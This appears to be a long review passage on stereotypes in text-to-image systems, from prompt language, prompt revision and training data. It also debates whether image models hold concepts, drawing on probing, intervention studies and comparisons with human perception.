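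$$\text{SoS} = \cos(\overline{\text{sem}}_c,\, e) - \cos(\overline{\text{sur}}_l,\, e)$$

where $e$ is the embedding of the image, $\overline{\text{sem}}_c$ the average for identity $c$ and $\overline{\text{sur}}_l$ the average for language $l$. Suppose that the picture from the Finnish prompt has a similarity of 0.70 to the average "German" image and 0.76 to the average image from Finnish prompts. Its score is −0.06, so the language has won. The score matched the majority verdict of three human judges on 74% of a sample of 450 images, and when it indicated that an image followed the language, it was right 95% of the time.

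Six of the seven models had a negative average, and Stable Diffusion XL had the lowest, at −0.048. AltDiffusion, a multilingual model, was the exception at 0.05. Zero is not an exact neutral point, because the two averages come from sets of images that differ in size and variety. Comparisons between models or languages are therefore more reliable than the sign of any one score.

Holtermann and colleagues also report that every model except AltDiffusion had a strong surface tendency in at least two languages, and some in as many as six. They call a tendency strong when the median score is in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language. Some combinations will always be in the lowest quarter, however well the models perform, so this result shows that the problem is spread over six models but not how severe it is.

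The clearest clue to the cause comes from AltDiffusion, which followed the prompt's meaning in most languages but its surface form in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, three languages it was not explicitly trained on. An encoder that can't extract the meaning of a Finnish sentence may still detect that the sentence is in Finnish. The language then influences the image more than the meaning does.

In these cases, the models often drew a stereotype. Stable Diffusion put trees in more than 68% of its images from Finnish prompts, typically as part of a snowy forest. Stable Diffusion 3 drew arid, sandy or bushy landscapes for more than 20% of the Amharic prompts. However, for prompts in Hindi, Japanese, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Amharic, Kandinsky 3 drew butterflies and dreamlike scenes, which are not a stereotype of any of the countries concerned. A low score can therefore mean just that the model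 failed to understand the prompt and drew what it usually draws when that happens.

Holtermann and colleagues then looked for where in the encoder the effect arises. They generated images from the output of every fourth layer, not just the last, in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Kandinsky 3. The scores were mostly just below zero in the early layers and fell further in later ones. The researchers suggest that encoders process meaning in the later layers, and that an encoder with too little exposure to a language represents superficial cues there instead.

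Images from early layers often look like abstract noise, so a score near zero may only mean the picture contains nothing to score. Comparing languages within the same layer avoids this problem. From layer 20 of Kandinsky 3's encoder onwards, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero, while those for most Asian languages kept falling. This suggests that the encoder's last layers resolve the meaning of some languages but not others.

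### A language model rewrites the prompt

Many commercial systems have a language model rewrite the user's prompt before the image model receives it. Users of the web versions usually can't see the rewritten prompt or turn off the rewriting. When somebody asked DALL-E 3 for "an opposition politician in Australia", the rewritten prompt put the Sydney Opera House behind the politician and a koala on a eucalyptus tree in the foreground, so an image model that drew the koala would be doing what the prompt specified.

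Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) studied this step in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, using a set of prompts called WORLDVIEW. The set covers 280 everyday subjects, such as a living room, a couple or a lawyer. Each subject appears once in English with no country named, and 31 more times with a country named, in a language spoken there, which makes 8,960 prompts. They sent every prompt to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5, three systems whose programming interfaces return the revised prompt.

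Their first measure, markedness, is the distance between the revised prompt for a country and the revised prompt for the same subject without one:

$$\text{markedness} = 1 - \cos(e_{\text{no country}},\, e_{\text{country}})$$

The United States had the lowest average in all three systems, between 0.21 and 0.31. Finland, with prompts in Finnish, reached 0.47 in DALL-E 3. This ranking suggests that the systems default to an American setting. A high value isn't necessarily a fault, though, since a lawyer's office in Helsinki should look different from one in Ohio.

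The second measure, flattening, is closer to what people mean by a stereotype. For each country, Urman and colleagues found the ten words that the revision step added unusually often compared with other countries, and counted the share of prompts that received at least one of them. Flattening is the average of this share, called the spread, and the proportion of the added vocabulary that was distinctive of the country. The spread, which is the more informative of the two, ranged from 77% to 96% for the Swiss and Nordic prompts. The language models added snow, pine and birch to Finnish scenes even when the subject was advertising, politics or family life. They added pyramids and sphinxes to Egyptian scenes, and sombreros and mariachi bands to Mexican ones.

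This evidence doesn't prove that the rewriting changes the pictures, because an image model trained on the web might draw Finland under snow anyway. To test this, Urman and colleagues took English prompts about four countries and paired each original with GPT-Image's revision. They gave both versions to two open image models that have no revision step, FLUX.2-dev and SDXL Lightning, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. Each model used the same settings for both versions, so any systematic difference between the pictures had to come from the revised wording. A vision-language model then described every picture, and the researchers counted how many descriptions contained particular words.

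| Country in prompt | Word in the description | FLUX.2-dev, original | FLUX.2-dev, revised | SDXL Lightning, original | SDXL Lightning, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | "jack" (from "Union Jack") | 11.7% | 39.8% | 1.8% | 17.9% |
| UK | "decker" (from "double-decker") | 5.5% | 16.1% | 1.1% | 12.8% |
| Australia | "desert" | 0% | 14.3% | 1.5% | 9.6% |
| Australia | "arid" | 2.6% | 13.6% | 2.2% | 11.4% |

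Revising the prompts clearly adds cultural stereotypes to the images, but the image models also add some on their own. With unrevised prompts, FLUX.2-dev put the British flag in about one in nine of its pictures of British life. This effect was stronger for India. The models already produced bindis, dhotis and curry from the original prompts, and the revised prompts added marigolds, the Taj Mahal and rangoli (decorative patterns on the ground).

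In the commercial systems, the revised prompts explain only part of what the images have in common. Urman and colleagues listed the 20 most distinctive words in the descriptions of each country's images and the 20 most distinctive words in its revised prompts. On average, between 33% and 46% of the description words were also on the prompt list, depending on the system. The comparison is rough because a prompt and a description can use different words for the same thing.

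The main experiment covered only English prompts, so Urman and colleagues added a smaller one on Switzerland to separate the effect of revision from that of language. They compared three sets of prompts: prompts in German, French or Italian, the same prompts in English with "in Switzerland" added, and revised versions of the English ones. Revision added lederhosen and fondue to the pictures. Changing only the language also altered the pictures, but the words that distinguished them were ones like "billboard" and "stovetop". Language and revision therefore seem to have separate effects, at least in this case.

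An earlier study of DALL-E 3, *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (Alsudais, 2025), shows how much the revision step can depend on the subject of the picture. Alsudais requested two pictures for each of 208 countries, one of a couple cooking at home and one of people playing football in a park. The revision step added "traditional" to 88.46% of the cooking prompts but only 4.33% of the football prompts. At least one person wore traditional dress in 52.88% of the cooking pictures and 27.4% of the football pictures.

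Traditional dress appeared in 57 football pictures, but only nine of the revised football prompts contained the word "traditional". At least 48 of those pictures therefore came from prompts without the word. The image model probably added much of the clothing itself, although some of these prompts may have named a garment directly. In the cooking prompts, "traditional" sometimes described the meal, which may be why 184 prompts contained the word but only 110 pictures showed traditional dress.

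In the football scene, traditional dress appeared in 81% of the pictures for the Middle East and North Africa and in none of those for North America. About half of the pictures for the Middle East and North Africa showed somebody playing in clothes unsuitable for football.

Alsudais also had CLIP and two other models rate how well each picture matched its prompt. For the cooking scene, all three gave higher average scores to the pictures with traditional dress, although the original prompt had not asked for it. The two groups contain different countries, so the comparison isn't exact. If an image generator also associates the prompt with traditional dress, guidance will exaggerate that association.

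### What the training images contribute

Image models without any revision step have national defaults of their own. Seo, Ismaila and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing Blindspots*, tested five open models on subjects such as houses, food, weddings and wildlife in China, India, Kenya, Korea, Nigeria and the United States, and also with no country named. They sorted each model's images into groups of similar pictures and recorded what proportion of each country's images fell into each group. Two countries are close when their proportions are alike. The closeness score combines the cosine similarity $c$ of the two sets of proportions with their Jensen–Shannon divergence $J$, a measure of how much two distributions differ:

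$$h = \frac{2c(1-J)}{c + (1-J)}$$

The score is 1 when the proportions are identical. The United States and the prompts that named no country had the highest score, 0.892, followed by China and Korea at 0.888 and Kenya and Nigeria at 0.864. These three scores are too close together to rank, but the American default appeared in all five models.

The United States was the only Western country in the test, so the result doesn't show whether the default is American or generally Western. Seo and colleagues called the default "Global-North" in their preprint and "U.S. like" in the version published in July 2026. Individual pictures also contained plain mistakes, such as Japanese elements in Chinese scenes and stereotyped wildlife in Kenyan ones.

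Seo and colleagues attribute such errors to training data in which some regions appear far more often than others. They are probably right, but they audited the models' output, not the data. The number of pictures per country is also unlikely to be the whole explanation, because it matters which pictures name the country in their captions. In *AI and stereotypes*, Belshaw quotes Heidari, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who suggested that a person labelling images may more easily label a Black man as "Nigerian" if he is wearing traditional dress. A model could then learn that "Nigerian" means traditional dress, even from a collection that shows Nigerians in the clothes they really wear.

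Press tests suggest that image generators put turbans on Indian men far too often. In October 2023, the news site Rest of World examined 100 images that Midjourney had made for "an Indian person". Ninety-nine seemed to show a man, nearly all of them over 60, and 92 had a turban or similar headwear. In May 2024, TechCrunch's Ivan Mehta tested Meta's image generator. His article, as quoted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2024), reported turbans in three or four out of five images of Indian men, whereas at most one man in 15 would wear one in Delhi. The Delhi figure is an estimate, but a low number is plausible because Sikhs, the main group of turban wearers, were about 3.4% of the city's population in the 2011 census, which TechRadar's *Generative AI bias may be far worse than we thought* cites. The Verge had found that the same generator added bindis and saris to pictures of Asian women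 unprompted, according to VentureBeat's *Meta's image generator has a problem with some mixed-race couples and friends*.

A simple calculation shows how uneven labelling could produce such figures. Suppose that one Indian man in 15 in the training pictures wears a turban, so the odds are 1 to 14, and that the words "Indian man" fit a picture with a turban $r$ times as well as one without. With guidance of strength $\gamma$, the odds of a turban in the generated image are

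$$\frac{1}{14} \times r^{\gamma}$$

For turbans to appear in 70% of the images, the odds have to be 7 to 3. Without guidance ($\gamma = 1$), that requires $r$ to be about 33, so people would have to mention the nationality 33 times as often when they see a turban as when they don't. At $\gamma = 2$, $r$ has to be 5.7, and at $\gamma = 4$ only 2.4, so a fairly mild labelling habit would be enough.

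This is one possible explanation, but the press tests can't confirm it. They covered only finished images, so a hidden revision step could instead have added the turbans. The tests also date from 2023 and 2024, and the systems have changed since.

### When language is good evidence about culture

Some of this is reasonable. Somebody who asks in Finnish for a picture of a house probably lives in Finland, so a Finnish house is a better guess than an American one. If the models' default is American, ignoring the language wouldn't produce a neutral picture either. Struppek and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that people could add a letter from their own script to get pictures closer to their own surroundings. Holtermann and colleagues think the language of the prompt may appropriately influence a picture of the president's house, but shouldn't influence one of a medieval knight.

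Inferring a person's nationality from the language of a prompt is no longer reasonable when the prompt states the nationality. A Finnish request for "a German person" could still justify a Finnish street in the background, but not a Finnish person. A single Greek alpha in an English sentence is weak evidence that the writer is Greek, and no evidence if software inserted it. Struppek and colleagues warn that a malicious prompt-writing tool could insert such letters deliberately to make a harmless request produce a racist picture. When a tool does this, the link between the letter and the culture is a spurious correlation.

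An inference can also be right in direction but far too strong. Some Indian men wear turbans, so some pictures of Indian men should show them. If TechCrunch's estimate is roughly right, about seven in 100 pictures should show a turban if the men are from Delhi, but 92 in 100 of Midjourney's did. A single picture can't reveal this kind of error. In *CULTURALFRAMES*, Nayak, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) had people from ten countries judge images of their own culture made by four generators. The judges rated 10% to 16% of the images stereotypical, depending on the model. They saw only one image per prompt from each model, so they had little chance of noticing such exaggerations.

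The same study shows that leaving out unrequested details can also be a mistake. One prompt describes a bride and groom exchanging vows at their Hindu wedding. It doesn't mention a priest or a sacred fire, but a picture without them gets the ceremony wrong. The judges rated the match with the prompt as less than perfect in 44% of cases, and about half of those ratings involved something the prompt implied but didn't state. Nayak and colleagues then took the 20 lowest-scoring prompts from each country and had a language model spell out the objects, family roles and settings that the occasion calls for. FLUX.1-dev's average score rose from 7.3 to 8.4. An automatic judge gave these scores, and its ratings agree only weakly with people's, but the gain suggests that revising prompts can correct a picture of a culture as well as distort it.

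The sacred fire is a core feature of a Hindu wedding, while the koala is a context feature unrelated to politicians. To add the fire and leave out the koala, a revision step has to consider the whole scene rather than apply a general rule about a country or group. Google's Gemini once produced racially diverse Nazi soldiers, which *Back to the Communities* (Kiden, Peter and colleagues, 2025) attributes to an effort to enforce diversity regardless of what the user had asked for.

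Kiden and colleagues worked with 59 people from 19 countries on ways to judge such pictures. A main lesson from their workshops was that members of a culture should do the judging. Even they often disagree. In Nayak and colleagues' study, agreement between judges on how well an image matched its prompt was 0.32, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

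## Three views of what the anomalies show

Most people agree that image models learn spurious correlations, but they disagree about whether a classifier that calls a garden feeder a hummingbird has any concept of a hummingbird, and whether a generator that draws a blue Earth when asked for a purple one has a concept of purple. This is partly because people use the word "concept" to mean several different things.

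### What counts as having a concept

Someone who says that a model has the concept of a cow might mean any of the following:

- The information is decodable: a simple readout, usually a linear classifier, can recover from the model's internal activations whether a picture shows a cow.
- The model relies on it: the output changes when somebody removes that information.
- It recombines freely: it works as well for a purple cow or a cow on a beach as for a brown cow in a field.
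- It carries across tasks: the same representation serves for naming cows, counting them and drawing them.
- It has ties to causes and uses in the world: cows eat grass and give milk, and a cow that walks onto a beach is still a cow.

Decodable information is easy to mistake for information that the model uses. Suppose a readout detects cows along a direction $w$ of length 1 in the embedding $z$, and the model computes its score for "cow" as $v \cdot z$. To remove what the readout found, a researcher subtracts the part of the embedding that lies along $w$:

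$$z' = z - (w \cdot z)\,w$$

The model's score then becomes

$$v \cdot z' = v \cdot z - (w \cdot z)(v \cdot w)$$

If $v$ and $w$ are at right angles, $v \cdot w = 0$ and the score stays the same. The readout can identify every cow correctly even though the model's answer doesn't depend on the information the readout uses.

Something similar happened when Lovering and Pavlick (2022) tested five networks in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that concepts must apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and act as causes and effects in thinking. To test for these properties, Lovering and Pavlick made simple pictures of 18 kinds, each with a nonsense name. Each kind combines a layout (horizontal, vertical or ring), a shape (rectangle, oval or polygon) and an outline (clean or fuzzy). A "dax", for example, is a horizontal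 row of ovals with clean outlines. Three of the networks were encoders already trained on ImageNet or on CLIP's captions, and the other two learned only from the new pictures.

| Question | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the name follow the defining features? | Change one defining feature and keep the rest of the picture the same | About 98% correct |
| Is "vertical" the same in every combination? | Train a readout on some combinations and test it on others | About 75% correct after the narrowest training, more after varied training |
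| Can one part be removed without harming the others? | Remove the layout from the embedding, then read out shape and outline | Mostly yes |
| Does the name depend on the parts? | Remove the layout, then ask for the name | No: the names still had the right layout far more often than chance |

So these networks had decodable, fairly reusable representations of the parts, but did not rely on them to name the whole. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may also represent each combination of parts as a single unit, and use that unit to name the whole.

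The failure could also be due to the method. It removed only the most prominent direction for each part, and other directions may carry the same information. Removing more directions damaged everything, including the parts that should have survived. The tests also don't cover other tasks, or causes and uses in the world, which a "dax" doesn't have.

### Associations without concepts

On one view, image models hold associations and no concepts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientists Ernest Davis and Melanie Mitchell are among the best-known critics who argue along these lines. Their case rests on the kind of mistake that models make. Somebody who takes a distant cow for a horse may still know what a cow is, but it's much harder to say this of somebody who looks at a cat with an elephant's skin texture and answers "elephant", as many image classifiers did. *Performance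 vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) lists this and similar errors. For example, classifiers labeled an overturned school bus on a wintry road a snowplow and an umbrella with a honeycomb pattern a chain-link fence. Each wrong answer fits a texture or a setting that often goes with the object named.

In their argument about shortcut learning, Geirhos and colleagues extend this doubt to the correct answers. If a shortcut such as "grass means cow" gives the right answer for most photographs, those answers are not evidence that the model represents cows.

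Adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a model, seem to support this. In the best-known one, a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence after a change too small for people to see. *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors* (Buckner 2021), a philosophical reply to the critics, quotes the researchers' comparison of such a classifier to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occurring data".

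Even a decodable representation may not reflect general knowledge. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) cites an example that Mitchell has also discussed. Researchers trained a network on legal moves in the board game Othello and found that they could read the state of the board from its activations. The network seemed to have learned how the game works, but a later analysis found a large collection of narrow rules instead. One rule applied only when a player had just moved on square A4 and two particular neighbouring squares were occupied.

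Critics also object that these models need far too many examples. ImageNet's full collection has 14 million labelled pictures, while a person can learn to recognise and draw a new handwritten character after seeing it once. Buckner replies that this undercounts what people see. Human vision takes in about ten to twelve images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives an infant 6,000 to 7,200 views of it. Buckner puts the total in the tens of thousands by adding replay during sleep and daydreaming, which is harder to count. Adults who learn a character from one example have also had years of practice with other characters.

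A more serious difficulty is that a system with concepts can make the same mistakes. Lovering and Pavlick repeated their first test after giving each of the 18 kinds its own colour in 99% of the training pictures. When the colours were mixed up in the test, the networks already trained on other images were right about 75% of the time, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The drop from 98% doesn't show that they lack symbols for shape and layout, because a program that represents every feature explicitly could also lose accuracy. The training data make a "dax" in the wrong colour improbable, and the best possible predictor called a cow on sand a camel for the same reason.

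The critics therefore need errors where the object is plainly visible and the right label is available. Neuhaus and colleagues found such errors when classifiers labeled feeders with bees on them "hummingbird", although "bee" was also an available label. Whether these errors show that the classifiers have "no concepts at all" depends on how much a concept requires. Buckner warns that critics who ask for "real" or "genuine" learning can raise the standard whenever a model meets it.

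### Concepts that something else hides

The opposite view is that the models do represent the concepts and that the anomalies arise elsewhere. Kumar and colleagues, who reject this view, call it representational optimism, the hope that good internal representations develop by themselves as data and computing power grow. They observe that people rarely state it outright. The view is appealing because it is hard to see how performance could keep improving if the representations behind it did not. Interpretability researchers, who study the inside of networks, have also found evidence for it, such as neurons that respond to the same concept in photographs, drawings and writing.

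On this view, an error can come from the data, if the context was the better evidence in training, or from the readout, if the last step weighs the available information badly or has no suitable label. In a generator, it can also come from the conditioning, which is how the prompt steers the image. Several of the cases above fit this view. When Huberman and colleagues changed only the early prompts, the same model drew a howling wolf in daylight. Stable Diffusion 2.1 learned to set the hands of a clock correctly when given the angles as numbers, but not when given the time in words.

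In 1965 the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, what somebody knows, from performance, what the person does on a given occasion. An English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone argues that comparisons between people and machines need the same distinction, and points to how psychologists study infants. Babies' poor control of their hands hides what they know about gravity. They drop their toys, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support than at one resting on a surface.

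Firestone proposes three ways to make such comparisons fair:

- Give machines human limits. Some changes that fool a network are too fine for the human eye or even for a computer screen, so a person's immunity to them says little about how the mind processes images.
- Give people the machine's limits. A classifier has to choose from its list even when nothing on it fits. Zhou and Firestone showed people meaningless patterns that networks had labelled "crossword puzzle", "bagel" and so on, and made them choose from the same kind of list. Their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would predict.
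- Fit the task to the system. As researchers cropped photographs more and more tightly, people's ability to recognise the object collapsed at a certain point, while that of networks declined gradually. But the crops had been chosen to suit people. When other researchers chose crops to suit the networks, the networks' accuracy collapsed just as suddenly.

The limited list explains the hummingbird error for empty feeders, but not for feeders with bees.

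Firestone's example of the elephant-skinned cat is less convincing as evidence of hidden competence. Geirhos and other colleagues trained networks on pictures in which texture no longer identified the object, and those networks classified by shape. Firestone concludes that the earlier networks could have used shape, though their training didn't require it. But the new networks had different training, so the experiment shows that this kind of network can learn to use shape. The original networks' answers alone are not enough to determine whether those networks already represented shape.

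The distinction could also be used to excuse any failure, since one can always blame some obstacle. Firestone's remedy is to identify the obstacle, remove it and test again. If the failure persists, that is evidence of missing competence. For example, researchers suspected that chimpanzees could not speak English only because of their vocal tracts, so they taught one sign language instead. It still failed to master the grammar. Firestone's comparable example for machines is a test of whether nine convolutional networks could judge if two shapes in a picture were the same. They performed at or near chance. On one such problem, the best network was still guessing after a million examples, while people needed six. The networks date from 2018, so the result shows how to establish a real difference but is not a guide to current models.

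### Concepts in pieces

A third group of researchers thinks the models represent something real, but badly. Kumar and colleagues propose that ordinary training tends to produce "fractured entangled representations". A representation is fractured when a model has several disconnected mechanisms for what should be one concept, each used in a different context. It is entangled when things that should be independent affect each other. Their hypothetical example is an image generator in which the neurons that change a person's hair colour also change the leaves in the background.

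Their main evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and the site made the next batch from them with random changes. A tiny neural network drew each image by taking the coordinates of a pixel and returning its colour. One line of breeding produced a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues took a network with the same layout but random weights, and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull. Its picture was practically identical to the original.

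The networks behind them were not. Since each neuron in such a network has a value at every pixel, researchers can display what it computes as an image. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate neurons corresponded to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final output. The mathematics of symmetry shows why this matters. A neuron that computes

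$$g(x) = e^{-x^2}$$

has the same value at $x$ and at $-x$, the mirror-image position. Any later neuron whose only information about left and right comes through $g$ must be symmetric too, whatever its weights. Changing a weight then changes both sides of the face together. In a network that has learned each side separately, the same change can distort one side and leave the other alone.

Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in both networks. In the bred network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight generally produced meaningless distortions. Two other Picbreeder images gave similar results. The researchers also checked whether the trained network was orderly when viewed along different combinations of neurons, and found no sign that it was.

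The comparison favours the bred network in one respect. People had guided its ancestors, whose images became symmetrical long before any resembled a skull. The other network was trained on a single picture, so it gained nothing by representing symmetry once instead of twice. A model trained on millions of faces would benefit much more from doing so. Kumar and colleagues accept that enough data might unify a fractured representation and suggest training one network on many skulls to test this, but they did not run that experiment. They expect the problem to persist wherever data is scarce.

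Kumar and colleagues also give an example from a real image generator, the one OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. When asked for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, it drew one correctly every time. When asked for the same picture of an ape, it failed in all three examples shown, with two extra thumbs in some and missing fingers in others. They infer that the model had a procedure for adding a thumb to a human hand but no general one. Critics could answer that it had only associated certain pictures with the words "man" and "extra thumb". An optimist could answer that it had the concept but the prompt didn't get it to apply the concept to the ape. All three explanations remain possible because there are so few images and the model's internals weren't examined.

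A model can behave correctly and still have a fractured representation. GPT-3 added pencils, pens and erasers correctly but got the same sum wrong three times out of three for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right, but it may have learned either one general way to add or enough separate ways to cover both cases. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, a 2025 paper that builds on the hypothesis, states formally that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still give different results when somebody intervenes on them. Researchers can therefore test the hypothesis mainly by examining a model's internals or giving it unusual requests.

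Two other works suggest different ways a concept can be partial. The networks that Lovering and Pavlick tested had reusable representations of "oval" and "horizontal", but apparently didn't use them to name a "dax". That resembles a fracture, if the removal method worked. Buckner suggests that classifiers may capture visual similarity without capturing what things are. People can see that an inkblot looks like a duck without thinking it is one. A network that answers "duck" has judged the resemblance correctly, but it doesn't distinguish resembling a duck from being one. Young children and adult chimpanzees also find that distinction difficult, and nobody had trained these networks to make it.

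### How people do when objects are out of place

People also make more mistakes when an object is in the wrong place, but the critics' argument assumes that people who know what a thing is don't make such mistakes. Buckner calls the habit of measuring machines against an inflated idea of human ability "anthropofabulation".

*The influence of scene context on object recognition* (Munneke, Brentari and Peelen, 2013) repeated an experiment by Davenport and Potter. Twelve people saw photographs for 80 milliseconds each and typed the name of the object in the foreground, such as a priest in a church or on a football field. They named 77.4% of the objects correctly when the background fitted and 56.0% when it didn't. Some of this difference could have come from colour, because the priest's robes matched the church wall. The researchers therefore made a new set of black and white pictures in which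 the fitting and unfitting objects had similar shapes, for example by swapping a street lamp with a living-room lamp. The difference was smaller but still clear, at 63.0% against 49.7%.

Unsuitable backgrounds also slow people down. *The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* reports the effect in both accuracy and reaction times. However, *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects* (Markov and Võ, 2025) reports that later researchers had trouble replicating the first experiments, which used line drawings and made people choose between given answers. Even in the naming task, some of the benefit of a suitable background may come from guessing. For example, someone who has glimpsed a dark figure in a church has good reason to type "priest" even without recognizing the figure.

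People rely more on context when an object is harder to see. In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) ran ten experiments with 80 people each, using 2,259 photographs of everyday scenes. In the experiment on object size, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, either whole or with everything outside a box around the object removed. Without context, they named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest. Seeing the whole picture multiplied their accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects but only by 1.1 for the largest, implying accuracies of about 66% and 74%. A neural network the researchers built for the task showed the same pattern, with factors of 2.5 and 1.05. Slightly blurring the surroundings made no measurable difference to people, so a rough impression of the scene was enough.

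Adversarial images can also fool people who see them only briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten networks would mistake, say, a cat for a dog. They first passed the images through a model of the eye's uneven sharpness so that people would be able to see the changes. Then 38 people saw the pictures for about 63 to 71 milliseconds and pressed one of two buttons. The researchers had left out pictures with large green lawns because almost all of them showed dogs, so people could have guessed the answer from the lawn.

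Any alteration might make a picture harder to recognise, so people also saw control photographs in which the same alteration was added upside down. The flipped alteration hardly affected the networks.

| Pictures | People tested | Less accurate than on unaltered pictures | Less accurate than with the upside-down alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | 35 | 29 | 22 |
| Spiders and snakes | 24 | 19 | 16 |
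| Broccoli and cabbage | 32 | 21 | 23 |

If the direction of the alteration made no difference, about half of the people should have done worse in the last column. Between 63% and 72% did, which is a modest effect. In another condition, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between "cat" and "dog" for an aeroplane altered towards "dog". More than half of the time, they chose the answer that the alteration favoured. Viewers with no time limit were generally not fooled.

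These experiments undermine the argument that anything which uses context must lack concepts, because the people who failed to recognise a priest on a football field knew what a priest was. The experiments also suggest that it is fair to compare many classifiers with people who see an image only briefly. The networks that Elsayed and colleagues used pass information in one direction only, whereas the brain also sends it back from later stages to earlier ones, and a longer look gives it time to do so.

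People's errors are a much weaker excuse for a classifier's when the object is large and clear. Removing the context barely affected people's accuracy on such objects, although Zhang and colleagues' figures compare full context with no context, not with misleading context. The size of the errors also matters. People who could type any word still named 56% of the misplaced objects after an 80-millisecond glimpse. The Waterbirds network got 60% in its worst group with only two answers to choose from, where guessing would get 50%. If people avoid a mistake by looking again, a classifier that can't look again lacks an important ability, whatever it represents.

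The comparison is also limited to recognition, since none of these experiments asked people to draw anything. Someone who briefly misidentifies a misplaced object can still draw a purple Earth on request, so the mistakes people make when looking quickly don't excuse a generator's failure to draw one.

### Where the views part

The three views disagree about whether a model represents an object separately from its context, whether its concepts survive new combinations and new tasks, and whether more data, larger models and repairs remove the false links. They lead to different expectations on each:

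| Question | Associations only | Concepts that something hides | Concepts in pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the object represented separately from its context? | No. Readouts for the object should fail when its usual context is missing. | Yes. The object should be decodable even when the answer is wrong, and a better readout should correct the answer. | Partly. The object should be decodable, but changing its representation should have patchy effects and alter unrelated things. |
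| Do concepts survive new combinations and tasks? | Only those close to the training examples. | Yes, once the prompt or the test gives proper access to them. | In some contexts, with failures in others that differ only slightly. |
| Do data, scale and repairs remove the false links? | They remove the links they target and leave the rest. | Yes, as the data, readouts and conditioning improve. | Errors become rarer but persist where data is scarce, and correct behaviour may hide a disordered representation. |

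A model's answers alone may not distinguish the view in the first column from the view in the last, since both predict that the model will succeed on familiar material and fail oddly on unfamiliar material. To tell them apart, researchers have to change something inside the model and see what else changes.

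## Is an object represented separately from its context?

Suppose a classifier labels a cow on a beach "camel". If the classifier has a concept of a cow but something hides it, the embedding should still contain a clear sign of the cow, and a better last layer would correct the answer. If the classifier has learned only associations, the embedding should contain no such sign. If its concepts are fragmented, the sign should be there but mixed with signs of other things.

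### What a probe can show

To test whether a model represents a cow separately from its context, researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's embedding alone whether a picture shows a cow. If nearly all the cows in the probe's training pictures stand on grass, the probe can score well by detecting grass. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) warn in *ICON Decomposition* that methods which test one concept at a time flag concepts that merely correlate with the outcome or with each other. A fair test therefore needs pictures in which the object and the context vary independently.

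Even a fair probe may find information that the network doesn't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies a vision transformer that had learned to count black shapes. It keeps one list of numbers for each patch of the picture and an extra list, the CLS token, from which it computes its answer. Huang and Chang gave it a picture with two shapes and the same picture with one shape removed. They then copied the numbers for a single patch from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. If the count changed, those numbers influenced it.

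In the last layers, a probe could read the count with more than 90% accuracy from a patch containing a shape, but transferring that patch had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, probes read the count poorly, but transferring a shape that was in both pictures did change the answer. Huang and Chang suggest that the network gathers the count into the CLS token in the middle layers and does not use the patches after that. They tested 20 pairs of artificial pictures in one network, so the result shows that what a probe can read may differ from what affects the answer, but not how common this is.

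*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found something similar in a much larger model, Qwen3-VL-8B, which handles images and text. While the model worked on two kinds of written puzzle, changing its activations along one direction had a very strong effect. But a probe on that direction told the two kinds of puzzle apart only 54% of the time, compared with an average of 82.5% for probes on random directions.

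Interventions can also mislead. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* describes a component of the activations in three language models that seemed to represent whether a sum was correct, because intervening on it could turn wrong answers about arithmetic into right ones. But on new examples, a probe on this component predicted the model's answer perfectly and the true answer no better than chance. Good evidence that an object is represented separately from its context therefore needs both a probe and an intervention, tested on pictures where the object and context don't match.

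### Retraining the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, combined the two in a simple procedure:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on lopsided data.
2. Discard its last layer and freeze everything else.
3. Take pictures that the network hasn't trained on and balance them, by keeping all of the smallest group and equally many random pictures from each of the others.
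4. Fit a new last layer to the embeddings of these pictures, with a penalty that sets many of its weights to zero. Repeat this for ten random selections and average the weights.

The new last layer is a probe whose output replaces the network's original prediction. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this approach on a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto matching and mismatched backgrounds, and on another trained to recognise blond hair in CelebA's portraits.

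| Dataset | Worst-group accuracy before | Worst-group accuracy after | Average accuracy before | Average accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |

The embeddings did not change, so they must already have contained the information about birds and hair. The averages fell because they weight each group by its share of the training data, where the context usually helps.

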